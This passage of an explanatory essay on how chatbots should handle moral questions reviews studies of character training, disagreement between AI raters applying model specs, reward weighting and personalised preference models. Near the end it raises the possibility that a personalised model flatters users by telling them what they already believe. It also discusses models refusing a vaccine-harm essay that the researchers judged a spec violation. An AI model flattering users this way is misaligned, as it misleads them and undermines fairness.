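To measure the change more broadly, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not reveal which. An AI rater then guessed the trait from the model's answer. Over 25,000 answers, this produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. The models also had stronger preferences among the traits after training, which the researchers call becoming more "opinionated".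 They didn't measure whether the models gave more moral opinions.

The new character also lasted beyond a single reply. In one test, the original Llama model answered a question, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". A classifier that tried to identify the character from the continuation had an F1 score (1 means no mistakes) of 0.79 for the model after step 4 and 0.95 after the full training. A disposition to give moral verdicts might be similarly stable, although nobody tested that. The researchers acknowledge that using models to judge models may introduce bias and circularity. The same model served as both the teacher and the AI rater that guessed the traits. All the trained models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

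In the daughter's case, a loving character and a frank one might reach the same conclusion but differ in tone and in whether they mention that she would be deciding what her mother may know. For a direct test, researchers could train two copies of a model on traits that are identical except for one statement, either "I say what I think when someone has to make a moral choice" or "I set out the positions and leave the choice to the person". They could then ask both copies the three test questions.

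The abortion question would be especially informative because a model that learned to be frank with the daughter might become frank about abortion too. A trait such as candour has no built-in limit, and Maiya and colleagues conclude that their models learned the spirit of the text, since training a trait also suppressed its opposites, which the written statements hadn't mentioned.

### The same text, different judgements

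A written rule helps only if the raters who apply it agree on what it requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had language models write several hundred thousand requests in which two values conflict, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. OpenAI's models answered a sample of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the full spec and judged whether the answers complied.

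Across 5,000 answers, Claude found a problem with 48.1%, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of raters agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance, which implies that all three agreed on about 58%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In Shafiei and colleagues' study, three people judging everyday dilemmas without a shared text had a kappa of 0.32. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the AI raters often disagreed even with the full text in front of them. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

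The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules, not to oversight or error. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer left out both topics but contained nothing false. o3 rated it compliant, while Claude faulted the omission for sacrificing factual accuracy. In another, a model explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. A chatbot trained with o3 as its rater would presumably learn to add more disclaimers than one trained with Claude, even though both raters were given the same rules.

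The rule about an objective point of view caused a similar problem. When two models discussed whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, one stressed fairness and the other stressed the market. The researchers count both answers as violations, but they point out that a neutral position may not exist on such questions.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also describe a case that depends on what counts as contested. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers say this breaks the rule about presenting any point on the opinion spectrum, partly because vaccine safety has become politically controversial. The models apparently treated it as settled fact. Public controversy seems a poor test of whether a question is open, since models would then have to survey views on slavery if enough people campaigned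 in its defence. Expert consensus is a better test for vaccines, but for moral questions people don't agree on who the experts are.

Anthropic's phrase about a lack of moral consensus leaves the same choice to the rater. One rater might look for organised political disagreement, find none about lying to people with dementia, and prefer the answer that gives a verdict. Another might reason that thoughtful carers disagree and prefer the answer that surveys their views. Both would be applying the text in good faith, and they would now agree on whether chatbots should give verdicts on uncontested questions, but they would still give the daughter's two answers opposite labels.

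Sometimes different answers comply with the same rule. When users asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for users to protect themselves. The AI raters judged all the answers compliant. A good survey and a good qualified verdict on the dementia question could also both comply, and the developer would still need a preference to decide between them.

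Disagreement about written rules is at least easier to investigate than disagreement in anonymous labels, because raters explain which rule they applied. It also shows developers where to look for problems in the rules. All five answers from OpenAI's models failed the compliance check on 0.7% of requests where the answers were similar, and on 9.7% where they differed most. When very different answers all break the rules, two rules may conflict, or all five models may simply have answered badly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples for such cases. An example about dementia would settle the question for every rater, because the company would have decided the answer.

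Differences between raters also make compliance scores harder to interpret. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec. Both models are now old. A different rater might have given different scores, and changing the rules can also change them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models followed the Model Spec better than before, but noted that policy changes might explain some of the improvement.

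### Scoring accuracy, coverage and commitment separately

Much of the disagreement about a moral answer comes from asking raters for a single overall judgement. Developers could instead ask them whether the factual claims are correct, whether the answer includes the main reasons on each side, and whether it says what is right or wrong in this case. Their answers would show whether two raters read the text differently or only have different priorities, as Cao and colleagues' raters mostly did.

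Raters need a clear scale for how far an answer commits to a position, because they can disagree about whether it takes one. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that asking a model directly for a number often gave unreliable scores. They instead had it first describe seven possible responses to a request, from strongly favouring a value to strongly opposing it, and then matched the actual answers to those descriptions. For the dementia question, a developer could write a similar scale that runs from a refusal, through a survey of views that leans one way, to an unqualified verdict.

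To train a chatbot, the developer must still combine the scores. Suppose the answers are equally accurate, so that only coverage $c$ and commitment $m$ matter:

$$r = c + w\,m$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $w$ is the weight on commitment relative to coverage. Suppose the survey scores 1 for coverage and 0 for commitment, the qualified verdict scores 0.8 for coverage and 1 for commitment, and the flat verdict scores 0.3 for coverage and 1 for commitment. Their rewards are then $1$, $0.8+w$ and $0.3+w$. The qualified verdict earns more than the survey whenever $w$ is above 0.2, and more than the flat verdict for any $w$.

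Raters could agree on every score in this example and still disagree about $w$. A developer who wants a survey on abortion and a verdict for the daughter needs $w$ below 0.2 for the first question and above 0.2 for the second. On slavery, rewarding coverage is itself a problem, because giving the case for slavery doesn't improve an answer. With separate scores, raters can't switch between helpfulness and fairness unnoticed, but whoever sets the weights and decides which positions deserve coverage still has to choose the boundary.

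### Recovering priorities from people's choices

Developers could try to learn such weights from people's choices instead of setting them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a method that expresses a person's apparent priorities in ordinary language and lets her correct them. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449.

For the dilemmas, a language model first listed reasons for choosing each of two actions. A model then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and adherence to tradition, and compared actions on each one. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated where every action stood on every dimension. A person's choices then follow a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

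$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k \theta_k\,[s_k(A)-s_k(B)]\right)$$

Here $s_k(A)$ is the estimated position of action $A$ on dimension $k$, $\theta_k$ is the weight this person gives the dimension, and $\sigma$ again turns the weighted difference into a probability. If she usually chooses the more private of two actions, her weight for privacy rises.

Each participant made 20 choices about which action was more ethical or understandable. After each choice, some participants also saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, and could remove a statement or change its strength. The final model combined the choices with these corrections.

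The model predicted choices it hadn't seen 8.1 percentage points better with the ten named dimensions than with ten random directions. Letting people confirm or remove statements added another 4.5 points on the dilemmas, and letting them adjust the strength added 2.3. These corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so a few clicks from a person can replace many comparisons.

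People's approval of the descriptions was a less reliable guide. For films, confirming or removing statements didn't improve predictions (−0.7 points), yet participants preferred the resulting profile of their tastes. A rater might likewise endorse "I want chatbots to be direct about moral questions" and then keep choosing answers that survey different views.

The method is also limited in how well it can recover a boundary from ratings. The dilemma experiment predicted which action a person found more ethical, not which kind of answer they wanted from a chatbot. Wojtowicz and colleagues produced 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, actionability and emotional resonance, but did not test them on people. These dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for the moral dilemmas.

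Even an accurate weight for actionability would favour actionable answers to every question, so it would not set a boundary. The rule for the daughter needs a dimension such as "gives a verdict when the person has to act". A language model proposes the dimensions before the participants choose, so their choices can't reveal this one if the model omits it. Movva and colleagues' method starts from the answers instead, but they analysed the answers without the prompts and could miss the same distinction. With either method, a researcher would have to look for the boundary deliberately.

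### A model for each person

The dilemma experiment fitted a separate set of weights to each participant. A chatbot could do the same with preferences about moral answers, giving verdicts to people who want them and surveys of different views to those who don't, so the boundary would be partly the user's choice. This would address cases where raters are split into firm camps, which an average describes badly and a mean-and-variance reward model can only flag.

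But a personal model fitted to someone who rewards only the verdicts she agrees with could learn to tell her what she already thinks. If it also knew how much weight she gives to privacy or tradition, it could do this on questions she had never discussed. Two sisters who disagree about lying to their mother might each be told confidently that she is right. This would conflict with Anthropic's aim that people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair.

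The chatbot would also have to start everyone from a default, so the company would still choose the boundary for new users. Participants in the dilemma study spent a median of 14 minutes on the task, but someone with an urgent question about her mother may never have rated a moral answer.

A more modest version would let people choose how much an answer commits to a view, without adapting the verdict to their opinions. The daughter could ask for a plain answer and get the same one as anyone else with the same facts. Developers could test this by changing only the user's stated moral views and checking that the verdict stays the same. They would also have to decide the limits of that choice, such as whether a user who prefers a survey of views should get one when she asks whether slavery was wrong.
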